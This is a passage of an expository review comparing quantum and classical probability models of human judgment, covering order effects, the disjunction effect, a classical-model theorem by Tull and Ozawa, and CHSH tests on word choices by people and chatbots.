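| Feminist and bank teller | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Both models put the four judgments in the right order, and both predict too high a probability for "or". The quantum model uses three adjustable numbers and the noise model five. The noise model also needs an error rate three times as high for combinations as for single events, although Costello and Watts describe the increase as small. These settings were picked by hand and are not best fits, but they show why the Linda problem alone is not enough to choose between the models.

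### Tests that separate noise from interference

Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, looked for cases where the two models disagree. In the quantum model, conjunction fallacies should be rare when questions are compatible, and questions should be compatible when people know both events well and judge them from the same background knowledge. So the researchers asked 83 students in Dublin to estimate the chance that a random day in Ireland would be cloudy, cold, sleety and so on, and the chance of each of 12 pairs of these conditions.

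Fallacies were common, with rates from 37% for "sunny and sleety" to 66% for "cloudy and sleety". The noise model implies that the rate rises with the gap between two averages, the estimate for the pair minus the estimate for its less likely member. The correlation between this gap and the fallacy rate was 0.93. The rate was above 50% for every pair with a positive gap and below 50% for every pair with a negative one.

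A quantum modeller could respond that cloud and sleet are incompatible questions after all. To test this, Costello and colleagues compared students who thought the first condition more likely with students who thought the second more likely. In the quantum model, these two groups evaluate the pair in opposite orders. Their estimates differed significantly for only one pair, "sunny and sleety", which had the lowest fallacy rate. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that this test is indirect, because they inferred the order of the students' thoughts from their ratings.

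Their next test was meant to work whether or not the questions are compatible. A day that is rainy or windy must be both, only rainy or only windy, so the probabilities of these three cases should add up to the probability of "rainy or windy". The quantum model also predicts this equality if people always consider the two conditions in the same order, because interference affects only judgments of a single event and the test includes none. In the noise model, noise pushes each estimate up, so the sum of the three estimates should be higher than the one estimate for "rainy or windy".

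In data from 66 people, it was too high for all nine pairs of conditions, by between 0.38 and 0.67. Interference cannot explain such excesses if people consider the events in a fixed order. But if people consider the more likely event first, the order can change from one combination to another, which could help the quantum model somewhat in explaining the excesses. Adding noise to people's responses would help more.

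Two further experiments used pairs of events in which one causes the other. If people evaluate the cause first, the quantum model allows them to judge the combination more probable than the effect, but not more probable than the cause. Costello and colleagues found both errors equally often, as the noise model predicts. This result counts against the rule that people evaluate causes first, which is what makes the quantum model's predictions definite.

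Pothos and Busemeyer accept that their model does not reproduce several of the sums that people's estimates obey, and wrote in 2022 that quantum modellers had yet to address the problem. They criticise noise and sampling models for lacking a settled account of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that Linda is a bank teller given that she is a feminist, and therefore explaining little about the effects of question order. They also cite Yearsley and Trueblood's study of political judgments as evidence against classical noise.

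The disagreement has led to a hybrid model, the quantum sequential sampler, built by Huang, Busemeyer, Ebelt and Pothos. In this model, a person's underlying probabilities can follow either classical or quantum rules, and a sampling process turns them into the numbers the person reports. It described a large new set of probability judgments better than the Bayesian sampler did. This is the most direct result favoring a model with quantum parts over a leading classical account of the conjunction fallacy. It doesn't vindicate the 2011 model, though, because the hybrid also uses the Bayesian sampler's idea that people report their beliefs through a noisy sampling process. Attributing the better fit to the quantum rules would also require testing a version with the same response process but only classical rules.

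### Cooperating when the other move is unknown

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without consulting each other. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Eldar Shafir and Tversky (1992) sometimes told players what their opponent had chosen. The defection rate was 97% when players knew that their opponent had defected, 84% when they knew that their opponent had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know their opponent's choice.

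An opponent must do one or the other, so the law of total probability gives

P(defect) = P(opponent defects) × 0.97 + P(opponent cooperates) × 0.84.

Whatever the player believes about the opponent, the result is between 84% and 97%, but the observed figure is 63%. This finding, called the disjunction effect, also violates the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice that says someone who prefers an action in every possible case should prefer it without knowing which case holds.

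Pothos and Busemeyer proposed a quantum model of the effect in 2009. It works as follows:

1. The space has four basic directions, one for each combination of the opponent's move and the player's.
2. A player who knows the opponent's move starts in the half of the space for that move. A player who doesn't know starts in a superposition of the two halves.
3. While the player deliberates, the state vector rotates. One part of the rotation comes from the payoffs and favours defection. The other part brings beliefs into line with intended actions, so that a player inclined to cooperate comes to expect cooperation. Pothos and Busemeyer base it on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's actions.
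4. The probability of defecting is the squared length of the projection onto the two directions in which the player defects.

Without the second part of the rotation, the possibilities "opponent defects" and "opponent cooperates" would stay at right angles, the cross term would be zero, and a player who doesn't know the opponent's move would defect at a rate between the rates for the two known moves.

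Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum Probabilistic Models Revisited*, compared this model with several others. The experiments they collected used various payoffs, and all showed a disjunction effect. The effect is usually smaller than in Shafir and Tversky's original study, however. On average, 64% of players defected without knowing the opponent's move, about 17 points below the midpoint (about 81%) between the defection rates when they knew the opponent had defected and when they knew the opponent had cooperated. In the original study, the midpoint was 90.5% and the shortfall was nearly 28 points. Pothos and Busemeyer also cite experiments from 1999, 2006, 2014 and 2020 with similar results.

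To reproduce the 64%, the 2009 model needs 0.51 for each of its two payoff parameters and 0.6865 for the strength of the dissonance effect. Moreira and Wichert varied these settings and found that the predictions are very sensitive to them and cover a wide range of probabilities. Pothos and Busemeyer say they predicted the sign and size of the interference from the payoffs and the dissonance principle. The principle gives a psychological reason for the direction of the effect, but matching a few averages by adjusting three numbers is weak evidence for the mechanism.

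The classical rival in these comparisons is a Markov model with the same four combinations, payoffs and dissonance effect. It fails because its probabilities always obey the law of total probability. It also assumes that players deliberate in the same way whether or not they know the opponent's move, but a classical model doesn't have to assume this. Suppose that 30% of players cooperate whenever they don't know the opponent's move, perhaps because they hope for the best joint outcome, and that the rest defect at 90.5%, the average rate when the move is known. The overall defection rate is then 0.7 × 90.5%, or 63%. This explanation uses one adjustable number to match one result, so the match is no evidence for it either. But it is close to Shafir and Tversky's own proposal that people stop thinking through the consequences of each case when they don't know which case they are in.

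Quantum modellers can improve on this stalemate by predicting something new. Pothos and Busemeyer cite a 2020 study by Broekaert and colleagues, which applied a very similar quantum model to a gambling task where people decide whether to bet again, either before or after learning the result of a first bet. The model implies that the disjunction effect should depend on whether people face the known or the unknown cases first, and the study found that it did. A fixed share of hopeful players would not produce that result, but a classical model in which earlier decisions change later ones could.

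### Attack or withdraw

James Townsend and colleagues designed a simpler test of total probability in 2000, and Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky analysed a later version in 2009. Participants saw pictures of narrow and wide faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. On some trials they first categorised the face as a "good guy" or a "bad guy", while on others they only made the decision.

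For narrow faces, participants chose "bad guy" 83% of the time and "good guy" 17% of the time. They then attacked in 63% of the "bad guy" cases and 41% of the "good guy" cases, which gives an overall attack rate of 59% (0.83 × 0.63 + 0.17 × 0.41). When they did not have to categorise the face, they attacked 69% of the time. This is higher than the attack rate after either category, so the difference could not arise just because participants silently sorted the faces in different proportions. For wide faces, the gap was only about 2 points.

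In the quantum account, a person who doesn't categorise the face reaches "attack" through both categories at once, and the paths interfere. With complex numbers, an angle θ sets the size and sign of the cross term:

0.69 = 0.523 + 0.070 + 2 × √(0.523 × 0.070) × cos θ.

The first two numbers are the probabilities of the two paths. Solving the equation gives a cosine of about 0.255 and an angle of about 1.31 radians, or 75 degrees. This angle is calculated from the observed attack rate, so it does not predict that rate. Since a cosine can have any value from −1 to 1, some angle would have fitted any attack rate between 21% and 97%.

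Yet the formula cannot fit some results from the prisoner's dilemma. In Shafir and Tversky's study, 3% of players cooperated when they knew their opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. If the unknown opponent is equally likely to do either, the probability of cooperating is 0.015 by the path where the opponent defects and 0.08 by the path where the opponent cooperates. The formula would need a cosine of about 4 to reach 0.37, but no angle has a cosine above 1.

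Changing the odds on the opponent's move does not help. The two projections have lengths √0.03 and √0.16, and however the model weights them, the squared length of their sum is at most 0.03 + 0.16. Cooperation therefore cannot exceed 19% in any model that represents not knowing the opponent's move as a superposition of the two known states and applies the same deliberation to all three states. The limit also holds when players differ, because it applies to each player and therefore to their average. Pothos and Busemeyer's 2009 model is of this type. It can match an average over several experiments, but not the study that inspired it.

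Moreira and Wichert explain that when data like these require a cosine larger than 1, Andrei Khrennikov's approach replaces it with a hyperbolic cosine, which has no upper limit. This extension can describe the data, but the resulting probabilities are no longer quantum probabilities.

Models of the face experiment have also moved beyond fitting one angle. In 2016, Wang and Busemeyer reported three experiments with 721 participants, in which interference appeared in only some conditions. They built their model from the payoffs and the dissonance principle used for the prisoner's dilemma, and argued that it explains the pattern better than Markov models or signal detection models, in which people choose by comparing noisy evidence with a threshold. In 2017, Moreira and Wichert tried to estimate the interference from the similarity between images. Both approaches restrict the angle using information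 other than the attack rate, which is necessary for predicting that rate.

The comparison still leaves out the familiar classical possibility that choosing a category changes what the person does next. Someone who has just pressed the "good guy" button may feel committed to withdrawing. Tull and Ozawa show that classical state-changing models can produce interference of this kind.

### Which rivals the quantum models have beaten

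The quantum model's clearest advantage over a specific non-Bayesian model is in describing how the order of evidence affects people's judgments. Medical professionals and mock jurors reach different conclusions when they receive the same evidence in a different order. A leading explanation was Hogarth and Einhorn's anchoring-and-adjustment model, in which people start from their current opinion and move it part of the way towards each new piece of evidence. Trueblood and Busemeyer compared the two models in 2011 and found that the quantum model described the judgments more accurately. Costello and colleagues, who criticize the quantum account of the conjunction fallacy, accept this result.

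The evidence for a quantum account of the conjunction fallacy is mixed. In one older rival account, people estimate the probability of a combination by averaging their estimates for its parts. Pothos and Busemeyer object that averaging ignores connections between events. If those connections matter, people should be more likely to commit the fallacy when one man is both over 55 and has had a heart attack than when the age and the heart attack belong to two different men. But some of the studies that Busemeyer and colleagues reviewed in 2009 found little or no such difference, which weakens the argument. The 2011 quantum model handles the link with order effects better than noise and sampling models do, but it does worse on sums of probabilities and on causes and effects. Only the quantum sequential sampler, which combines ideas from both kinds of model, has fitted the data better than the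 Bayesian sampler in a direct comparison.

The prisoner's dilemma and the face experiment favour quantum models only over a narrower set of rivals, namely Bayesian models and those Markov or signal detection models that obey the law of total probability. The same is true of two other findings that Pothos and Busemeyer review. In a 2016 experiment by Yearsley and Pothos, people read a series of clues about a suspect whom they initially assumed to be innocent. The quantum model implies that people's opinions should change more slowly the more often they state them, because each judgment tends to return the state vector to where it was. A Bayesian model could not reproduce this slowing. In a 2017 study, Basieva and colleagues found that people who had thought a suspect almost certainly innocent could later become confident that the suspect was guilty. Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero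 can never rise, and starting from a very small probability instead did not produce a large enough change.

In both experiments, the Bayesian models did not allow a judgment to alter the mind of the person making it. Social psychologists have long held that judgments do this, for example by drawing attention to evidence that supports them. A fair test of quantum probability would add this effect to the classical model and then compare how much each model has to assume.

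## A classical model for every sequence of answers

In April 2026, Tull and Ozawa proved that for any experiment that asks questions in sequence, some classical model reproduces the probabilities of the answers exactly, provided that later questions do not alter earlier answers. In these models, giving an answer can change the person's state. Order effects, interference and the conjunction fallacy therefore cannot rule out a classical account, though the theorem does not guarantee that the account is a good one.

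### The condition and the proof

Tull and Ozawa call their condition "no-signalling from the future". Suppose one group of people hears the Clinton question followed by the Gore question, and another hears the Clinton question followed by one about the economy. Neither group knows what is coming next, so, apart from chance variation, the share who say yes to Clinton should be the same in both.

In symbols, let P(Aa, Bb) be the probability of answer a to question A followed by answer b to question B. Then for every answer a and every pair of follow-up questions B and C,

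Σ_b P(Aa, Bb) = Σ_c P(Aa, Cc).

For longer interviews, a classical model requires that the probabilities of the first k answers be the same whatever questions follow. A well-run interview should meet this condition, but a printed questionnaire might not, because people can read ahead. The Clinton–Gore poll meets it trivially, since each opening question had only one follow-up. Quantum models require it too, so data that violated it would count against both kinds of model.

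The proof uses the record of the interview as the person's mental state:

1. The person starts with an empty record.
2. When a question comes, the probability of each answer is P(record followed by that answer) / P(record), calculated from the experimental data.
3. The person gives an answer with that probability and adds the question and answer to the record.

The probability of a whole interview is the product of these fractions, and everything except the last numerator cancels. For three questions,

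P(Aa) × P(Aa, Bb)/P(Aa) × P(Aa, Bb, Cc)/P(Aa, Bb) = P(Aa, Bb, Cc).

Without the condition, P(Aa) could have a different value for each possible follow-up, and step 2 would have no single number to use.

The theorem also covers some tests that researchers designed to be stricter. In 2010, Harald Atmanspacher and Thomas Filk proposed testing for quantum behaviour with the "temporal Bell inequality". A person answers the same yes/no question at two of three moments. If answering has no effect on the person, the first and third answers cannot differ more often than the first and second differ plus how often the second and third differ. Quantum models can exceed this limit, but so can classical models in which answering changes the person's state.

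### Three states for the Clinton–Gore poll

For two yes/no questions, three states are enough: "not yet asked", "last said yes" and "last said no". The record does not have to include the first question, because if the Gore question comes second, the first must have been about Clinton. The poll's own figures then give these probabilities:

| Question | State beforehand | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
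| Clinton | Not yet asked | 0.535 | 0.465 |
| Clinton | Last said yes | 0.739 | 0.261 |
| Clinton | Last said no | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| Gore | Not yet asked | 0.762 | 0.238 |
| Gore | Last said yes | 0.916 | 0.084 |
| Gore | Last said no | 0.380 | 0.620 |

After answering, the person moves to the state "last said yes" or "last said no". The probability of two yeses is 0.535 × 0.916 = 0.490 when the Clinton question comes first and 0.762 × 0.739 = 0.563 when the Gore question comes first. Both match the poll, as do the probabilities of the other six combinations.

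Three states also reproduce the interference in the face experiment, because people who have not categorised the face can attack with a different probability from those who have just said "good guy" or "bad guy".

This perfect fit is no evidence that people work this way. The table has six adjustable numbers, one for each row, and the poll has six independent results, because the four shares in each question order must add up to 1. A table like this would fit any pair of yes/no questions, including the baseball poll that violates the QQ equality.

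The model also predicts badly when the interview changes. If the interviewer asks about Clinton twice in a row, a person who says yes the first time is then in the state "last said yes", so the model gives them a 26% chance of saying no the second time.

Tull and Ozawa correct this with a larger model. Its state records the answers about Clinton and Gore, each as "yes", "no" or "not yet asked", giving nine possible states. If the person has already answered a question, they repeat their answer. Otherwise, the probabilities come from the table above. This model still fits the poll exactly, and it combines order effects with fully repeatable answers, which no projective model can do. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) notes that real people are less consistent than this.

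In both models, everyone starts in the same state and has no opinion of either man until an interviewer asks. So the idea that questions create opinions, as in Busemeyer and Bruza's example of the undecided juror, does not require quantum probability. But it is hard to believe that no American adult in 1997 had an opinion of the president before being asked.

### How the number of states grows

Suppose an interviewer alternates between two yes/no questions, starting with either one. After k answers there are 2^k possible records. A model of n questions needs every record from length 0 to length n − 1, which makes

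1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

states. That is 3 states for two questions, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Fixed alternation keeps the number low, because the model can work out from the next question which ones came before. If the interviewer could ask ten different questions in any order, the record would have to include the questions too, and the model would need about 2.4 billion states.

Each state needs a probability of yes for each question, so the model of ten alternating questions has 2,046 adjustable numbers. The data also contain 2,046 independent results, 1,023 for each starting question, so the model restates the data without simplifying them. A two-dimensional projective model with real numbers would describe the same interview with two adjustable numbers, the angle between the two questions and the angle of the starting state. That model is too simple for the Clinton–Gore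 poll, but it shows how few adjustable numbers a quantum model could need if it fit the data.

### Copiers and contrarians

Ozawa and Khrennikov's *Modeling Combination of Question Order Effect, Response Replicability Effect, and QQ-Equality* contains a more informative model of the poll. Each person begins with a private opinion of Clinton, a private opinion of Gore and one of three personalities. They answer each question with their current opinion, and their personality determines what happens to the other opinion:

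- A steady person's other opinion stays as it was.
- A copier's other opinion changes to match the answer just given.
- A contrarian's other opinion changes to the opposite of that answer.

The model uses Ozawa and Khrennikov's rules with new names. It is deterministic because a person's starting state fixes every answer they will give. The only random element is which people the interviewer reaches.

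The mix that best fits the poll is 60% steady people, 33% copiers and 7% contrarians. Overall, 52% privately trust both men, 24% trust only Gore, 2% trust only Clinton and 22% trust neither. When the Clinton question comes first, two groups say yes twice: steady people who trust both men (0.604 × 0.518 = 0.313) and copiers who trust Clinton (0.329 × 0.534 = 0.176). Their total is 0.489, compared with 0.490 in the poll. When the Gore question comes first, the second group is instead the copiers who trust Gore, and the total rises to 0.564, compared with 0.563 in the poll.

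All eight of the model's shares are within 0.75% of the poll's figures in relative terms, and the largest gap is 0.14 percentage points. The gaps arise because the model satisfies the QQ equality exactly, while the poll's two disagreement rates differ by about 0.3 points. Ozawa and Khrennikov first adjusted the poll's shares slightly so that the equality held, and the model reproduced the adjusted shares exactly.

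The rules make it easy to see where each effect comes from:

- **Order effects** arise because copiers and contrarians carry their first answer over to the second question.
- **The QQ equality** holds because copiers never give two different answers, contrarians always do, and steady people do so only if their private opinions differ. None of this depends on the order of the questions.
- **Answers are repeatable** because the second question cannot undo the first answer. A copier's second answer matches the first, so copying it back changes nothing. A contrarian's second answer is the opposite of the first, and reversing it gives the first answer again.

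Ozawa and Khrennikov presented this as a quantum model, and its rules for changing opinions are quantum instruments. But its two questions are compatible, and the order effect comes entirely from the changes of opinion after each answer. The model's predictions depend only on how many people start in each of the 12 definite states, so superpositions make no difference to them. Ozawa's later paper with Tull accordingly treats it as a deterministic classical model.

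Unlike the three-state table, this model can be contradicted by data. It has five adjustable numbers, three for the private opinions and two for the personalities, and it assumes that personality does not depend on opinion. The changes in the two ratings must therefore add up to 2 × c × (1 − a − b), where c is the share of contrarians and a and b are the ratings when each question comes first. In Gallup's racial hostility poll, a was 0.42 and b was 0.46, and the ratings rose by a total of 22 points when each question came second, so about 92% of people would have to be contrarians. But contrarians always give two different answers, and fewer than 20% of the respondents gave different answers.

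Letting personality depend on opinion might rescue the model, but it would then have 11 adjustable numbers. Ozawa and Khrennikov themselves say that with that many, a fit could probably always be found.

### The same structure in language models

In the theorem's construction, a record of past questions and answers determines the probabilities of the next answer. A language model works the same way, with its text as the record. If a researcher asks it a question, adds its answer to the text and then asks another question, the probability of the next answer can depend on all the text so far.

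*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) makes this precise. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so it is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit within this limit. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) pads short texts with a "null" token, which has the same role as "not yet asked" in the poll table.

With 50,000 possible tokens and texts of up to 1,000 tokens, the number of states has about 4,700 digits. Grammar and meaning rule out most of these texts, but even if only ten tokens could plausibly come next at each step, the number would still have more than 1,000 digits. No computer could store a table of that size. A neural network instead calculates the probabilities from its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

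Classical machines can therefore, in principle, reproduce any pattern in people's answers to a sequence of questions, because some function from the text of an interview to the probabilities of the next answer produces that pattern. The theorem's condition holds whenever the researcher adds each question only after the model has answered the previous one. It can fail if both questions appear in the text from the start, as it can with a printed questionnaire.

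However, the theorem does not show that training will lead a network to this function. A language model might have no order effects at all, or its answers might shift in the opposite direction from people's. Only experiments can show whether its order effects match theirs. Even a perfect match would not explain human judgment. The three-state table matches the poll exactly, but it does not explain why hearing about Gore first improved Clinton's rating.

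### The case for simpler models

Quantum modellers can accept the theorem and still prefer their own approach. The theorem shows that a classical model exists for any sequence of questions that meets its condition, but not that this model is as simple as the quantum one. Whether an equally simple classical model is known depends on which results a model has to explain and how many adjustable parameters it needs.

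For the Clinton–Gore poll alone, quantum probability has no clear advantage:

| Model of the poll | Adjustable numbers | Always obeys the QQ equality | Always repeats earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 6 | No | No |
| Nine states | 6 | No | Yes |
| Private opinions, with everyone repeating their last answer one time in three | 4 | Yes | No |
| Steady people, copiers and contrarians | 5 | Yes | Yes |
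| Projective, with four real dimensions and a plane for each answer | 5 | Yes | No |

The projective model in the last row needs five numbers: two for the angles between the planes and three for the direction of the state vector. That is only one fewer than the three-state table needs, and the difference corresponds to the QQ equality, which reduces the poll's six independent results to five.

Quantum modellers have a stronger argument when they consider many surveys together. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* stresses that the projective model has no free parameter that could be adjusted to fit a failure of the QQ equality. If people worked like the three-state table, the equality's close fit across 72 datasets would be a coincidence. Tull and Ozawa acknowledge that the models from their theorem essentially encode the data, and that a projective model which explained a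 large dataset with very few parameters would be compelling evidence for the quantum approach.

This argument is weaker against classical models that assume something about how people behave, because some of them also satisfy the equality. The repeat-choice models of Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder are stronger alternatives than the simple repetition and copier models, which fail on the racial hostility poll.

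Another defence of quantum models is that the question itself should determine how an answer changes the mental state, which leaves modellers less freedom to fit the data. But quantum modellers have to drop this rule to combine order effects with repeatable answers, which gives them the same kind of freedom as classical state-changing models.

*Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* tries to identify a narrower class of quantum measurements that suits human judgment, including repeatable measurements that are not projective. Tull and Ozawa suggest looking for a classical counterpart, in which measuring something disturbs it but the modeller cannot choose the disturbance freely. They think such a theory might explain the findings best.

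*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studies random processes that a small quantum model can describe but no classical model with a finite number of states can. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to sequences of a fixed length and allows the number of classical states to grow with that length. Researchers have not shown that human answers form such a process. Doing so would require long sequences of questions, and most experiments in quantum cognition use only two or three.

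## "The Animal Acts": Bell tests on word combinations in people and chatbots

A classical model can reproduce any sequence of answers because each answer may change the mental state that the next question acts on. That explanation would fail for two questions that act on separate parts of a system and cannot influence each other. Physicists use such pairs of measurements in Bell tests, which can rule out classical explanations that a sequence of questions cannot rule out. Quantum modellers have used the arithmetic of these tests in experiments on people and, more recently, on chatbots.

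### The CHSH inequality and its assumptions

Suppose Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms. A coin toss decides whether Ann hears question A or A′, and another decides whether Ben hears B or B′. Each question has two possible answers, scored +1 and −1. The correlation E(A,B) is the average of Ann's score times Ben's when they hear A and B. It is 1 if their scores always match and −1 if they never do. The CHSH value, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, combines four correlations:

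E(A′,B′) + E(A′,B) + E(A,B′) − E(A,B).

Suppose that Ann has a definite answer ready for each of her questions, a and a′, and that Ben has b and b′. The four products then combine to

a′(b′ + b) + a(b′ − b).

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is 0, and if they differ, the first bracket is 0. In both cases the total is 2 or −2, so the average over many rounds lies between −2 and 2. Answering at random does not change these limits, because a random strategy is a mixture of definite ones.

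The proof allows Ann and Ben to agree on any plan beforehand. It assumes that each answer then depends only on the plan and the question heard in that room, and that the plan doesn't depend on how the coins will land. In 1964 John Bell proved that any physical theory that meets these assumptions must obey limits of this kind, and that quantum theory breaks them. Measurements on entangled particles, which quantum theory can describe only as a pair, can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. John Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments that confirmed such violations.

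Quantum theory also obeys the marginal law in these experiments. The chance of each answer to Ann's question A is the same whether Ben hears B or B′. Otherwise Ben could send Ann a message through his choice of question.

Tull and Ozawa explain what a Bell test could add to the study of judgment. If two questions act on separate parts of a person's mental state, an answer may change its own part but not the other, so the limit of 2 applies even to classical state-changing models. A convincing test would have to meet these conditions:

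- It is natural to treat the questions as acting on separate parts of the mental state, and ideally they show no order effect when asked one after the other.
- The answers obey the marginal law.
- The CHSH value is above 2.
- It is no higher than 2.83, if the aim is to support quantum theory in particular.

The first condition matters most. Tull and Ozawa proved that any data obeying the marginal law have a classical model in which the questions are asked one after the other, their order makes no difference, and the second answer can depend on the first question and its answer. The CHSH value rules out classical models only if something prevents that dependence.

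Tull and Ozawa suggest an experiment in which people watch a video and answer one question about the sound, such as whether it was loud, and one about the picture, such as whether it was red. They expect the marginal law to be the main obstacle, because so much in the mind is interconnected.

### Eighty-one people and four animals

Aerts and Sozzo (2011), in *Quantum structure in cognition*, gave 81 people a questionnaire about the phrase "The Animal Acts". Each item offered two animals and two sounds, and participants picked the combination that seemed the best example of the phrase. With Horse or Bear and Growls or Whinnies, for example, they chose between "The Horse Growls", "The Horse Whinnies", "The Bear Growls" and "The Bear Whinnies". Three more items covered the other pairings of Horse or Bear and Tiger or Cat with Growls or Whinnies and Snorts or Meows. This table gives the number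 of people who picked each combination:

| | Growls | Whinnies | Snorts | Meows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4 | 51 | 48 | 2 |
| Bear | 21 | 5 | 24 | 7 |
| Tiger | 63 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Cat | 7 | 4 | 8 | 54 |

Question A is the choice between Horse and Bear, and A′ is the choice between Tiger and Cat. B is the choice between Growls and Whinnies, and B′ is the choice between Snorts and Meows. Horse, Tiger, Growls and Snorts score +1, and the other options score −1. The correlations are −0.78 for A with B, 0.65 for A′ with B, 0.36 for A with B′ and 0.63 for A′ with B′. The CHSH value is 0.63 + 0.65 + 0.36 − (−0.78) = 2.42.

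Aerts and Sozzo concluded that the concepts Animal and Acts are entangled, meaning that their correlations break the inequality. They also asked people about animals and sounds separately, and calculated that the CHSH value would be about −0.2 if one person chose the animal and another independently chose the sound. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that people match the sound to the animal.

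The group repeated the test in *Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound* (2021) and obtained 2.79, so the high value is unlikely to be a fluke.

The violation is also easy to explain from the most popular choices in the four items, which were "The Horse Whinnies", "The Horse Snorts", "The Tiger Growls" and "The Cat Meows". Anyone who makes all four choices has correlations of −1, 1, 1 and 1, and a CHSH value of 4. Aerts and Sozzo used the same reasoning to predict a violation before they reported the data. The group's value was below 4 because some people made less obvious choices.

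### The same test on ChatGPT and Gemini

Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, gave the test to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, beginning with a guided conversation that presented the four items in turn. ChatGPT made the same four choices as most people and gave familiarity as a reason, noting that horses are known for whinnying. Both chatbots' answers produced a CHSH value of 4.

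The researchers then collected 81 sets of answers from each chatbot for each of two prompts. The exploratory prompt asked for imagination, creativity and originality, much as the human questionnaire had invited people to use imagination and feeling. The neutral prompt asked only for a good example of the phrase.

| Respondents | CHSH value |
|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 |
| ChatGPT, exploratory prompt | 2.25 |
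| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 |
| Gemini, exploratory prompt | 2.12 |
| Gemini, neutral prompt | 4 |

Aerts and colleagues consider these results consistent with the human ones. They argue that language models organise meaning in a quantum-like way in the vector spaces built on top of their neural networks, and that human thought developed the same structure in a different way. They call this "evolutionary convergence".

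People and chatbots made similar choices, as expected of models trained on human-written text, but both chatbots had lower CHSH values when the prompt encouraged originality. The CHSH value in this test mostly measures how reliably the respondent picks the obvious animal and sound. A simple list of animals and their noises would score 4.

The procedure was also far from a Bell test. Each prompt contained all four items, a request for ten or eleven sets of answers at once, and an instruction to disregard the earlier sets. The model could therefore read every pair of options before answering, and its later answers could depend on its earlier ones.

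### Sounds that depend on the animals on offer

In the human data, people chose "Growls" 25 times out of 81, or 31%, when the animals were Horse and Bear. When the animals were Tiger and Cat, they chose it 70 times, or 86%. Under the marginal law, these percentages would be equal. The law fails for the other choices too, and it also fails for ChatGPT with the neutral prompt:

| Choice | Paired with | People | ChatGPT |
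|---|---|---|---|
| Growls, not Whinnies | Horse or Bear | 31% | 54% |
| | Tiger or Cat | 86% | 100% |
| Snorts, not Meows | Horse or Bear | 89% | 100% |
| | Tiger or Cat | 25% | 4% |
| Horse, not Bear | Growls or Whinnies | 68% | 53% |
| | Snorts or Meows | 62% | 84% |
| Tiger, not Cat | Growls or Whinnies | 86% | 78% |
| | Snorts or Meows | 23% | 4% |

The ChatGPT figures include the researchers' September 2026 correction. Their original table had swapped the results for "The Cat Growls" and "The Cat Whinnies", although the CHSH value was right.

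Aerts and colleagues argue that a value above 2 rules out a single classical joint distribution for the answers. This is true, but the percentages already rule it out, because one variable cannot be "Growls" both 31% and 86% of the time. The obvious explanation is that the animals on offer influence the choice of sound.

A theory called Contextuality-by-Default allows for such influences. Researchers who use it treat the choice of sound as one variable when it is paired with Horse and Bear, and as another when it is paired with Tiger and Cat. They then calculate the minimum share of people for whom the two must differ, which is 56% here because the share of "Growls" changes by 56 percentage points.

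In the proof of the limit of 2, each answer appears in two of the four products. If the answer differs between those two pairings, one product changes sign, which can add 2 to the total. Direct influence can therefore explain any CHSH value up to

2 + 2 × (the sum of the four shifts).

Contextuality remains only if the value still exceeds 2 after subtracting twice the sum of the shifts. For the 81 people, the shifts are 0.556 for Growls, 0.642 for Snorts, 0.062 for Horse and 0.630 for Tiger, and twice their sum is 3.78. Subtracting this from 2.42 leaves −1.36, far below 2, so no contextuality remains. Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015) reached the same result in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*

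The same calculation works for ChatGPT and for two other human experiments that Tull and Ozawa describe. In one, Aerts's group asked people to pick good examples of "two different wind directions". In the other, Bruza and colleagues studied how people interpret the ambiguous phrase "ring pen". Each CHSH value below is the largest that any placement of the minus sign gives.

| Test | CHSH value | Twice the sum of the shifts | Remainder |
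|---|---|---|---|
| "The Animal Acts", people | 2.42 | 3.78 | −1.36 |
| "The Animal Acts", ChatGPT, exploratory prompt | 2.25 | 3.75 | −1.51 |
| "The Animal Acts", ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 | 4.94 | −1.85 |
| "The Animal Acts", the four obvious choices | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| "Two different wind directions", people | 2.48 | 0.68 | 1.80 |
| "Ring pen", people | 2.60 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

None of the remainders exceeds 2, although the wind directions come close. "The Animal Acts" could not have passed, because direct influence can explain any value up to 4, the mathematical maximum, when the shifts add up to 1 or more. They add up to 1.89 for people and 2.47 for ChatGPT with the neutral prompt. Aerts and colleagues did not publish Gemini's separate percentages, so readers cannot apply the correction to its results.

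Dzhafarov and colleagues also examined 73 pairs of survey questions asked in both orders, including the Clinton–Gore poll. For these data, contextuality requires the correlation between the two answers to change by more than the ratings do. Under the QQ equality the correlation does not change, so a poll that satisfies it cannot show contextuality. Only one of the 73 pairs gave a suspicious result, which could easily be due to chance. *Advanced Analysis of Quantum Contextuality in a Psychophysical Double-Detection Experiment* (2016) again describes a large body of behavioural experiments in which direct influence explains all the results.

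Aerts's group has long accepted that the marginal law fails. In *Quantum Structure in Cognition, Origins, Developments, Successes and Expectations* (2015), it attributed the failure to "entangled measurements", which act on both concepts at once. A quantum model with such measurements can describe the data, but Tull and Ozawa point out that no version of Bell's theorem rules out classical models that are also allowed to treat the two choices as one joint question. The simplest of these models lists the probability of each combination in each item.

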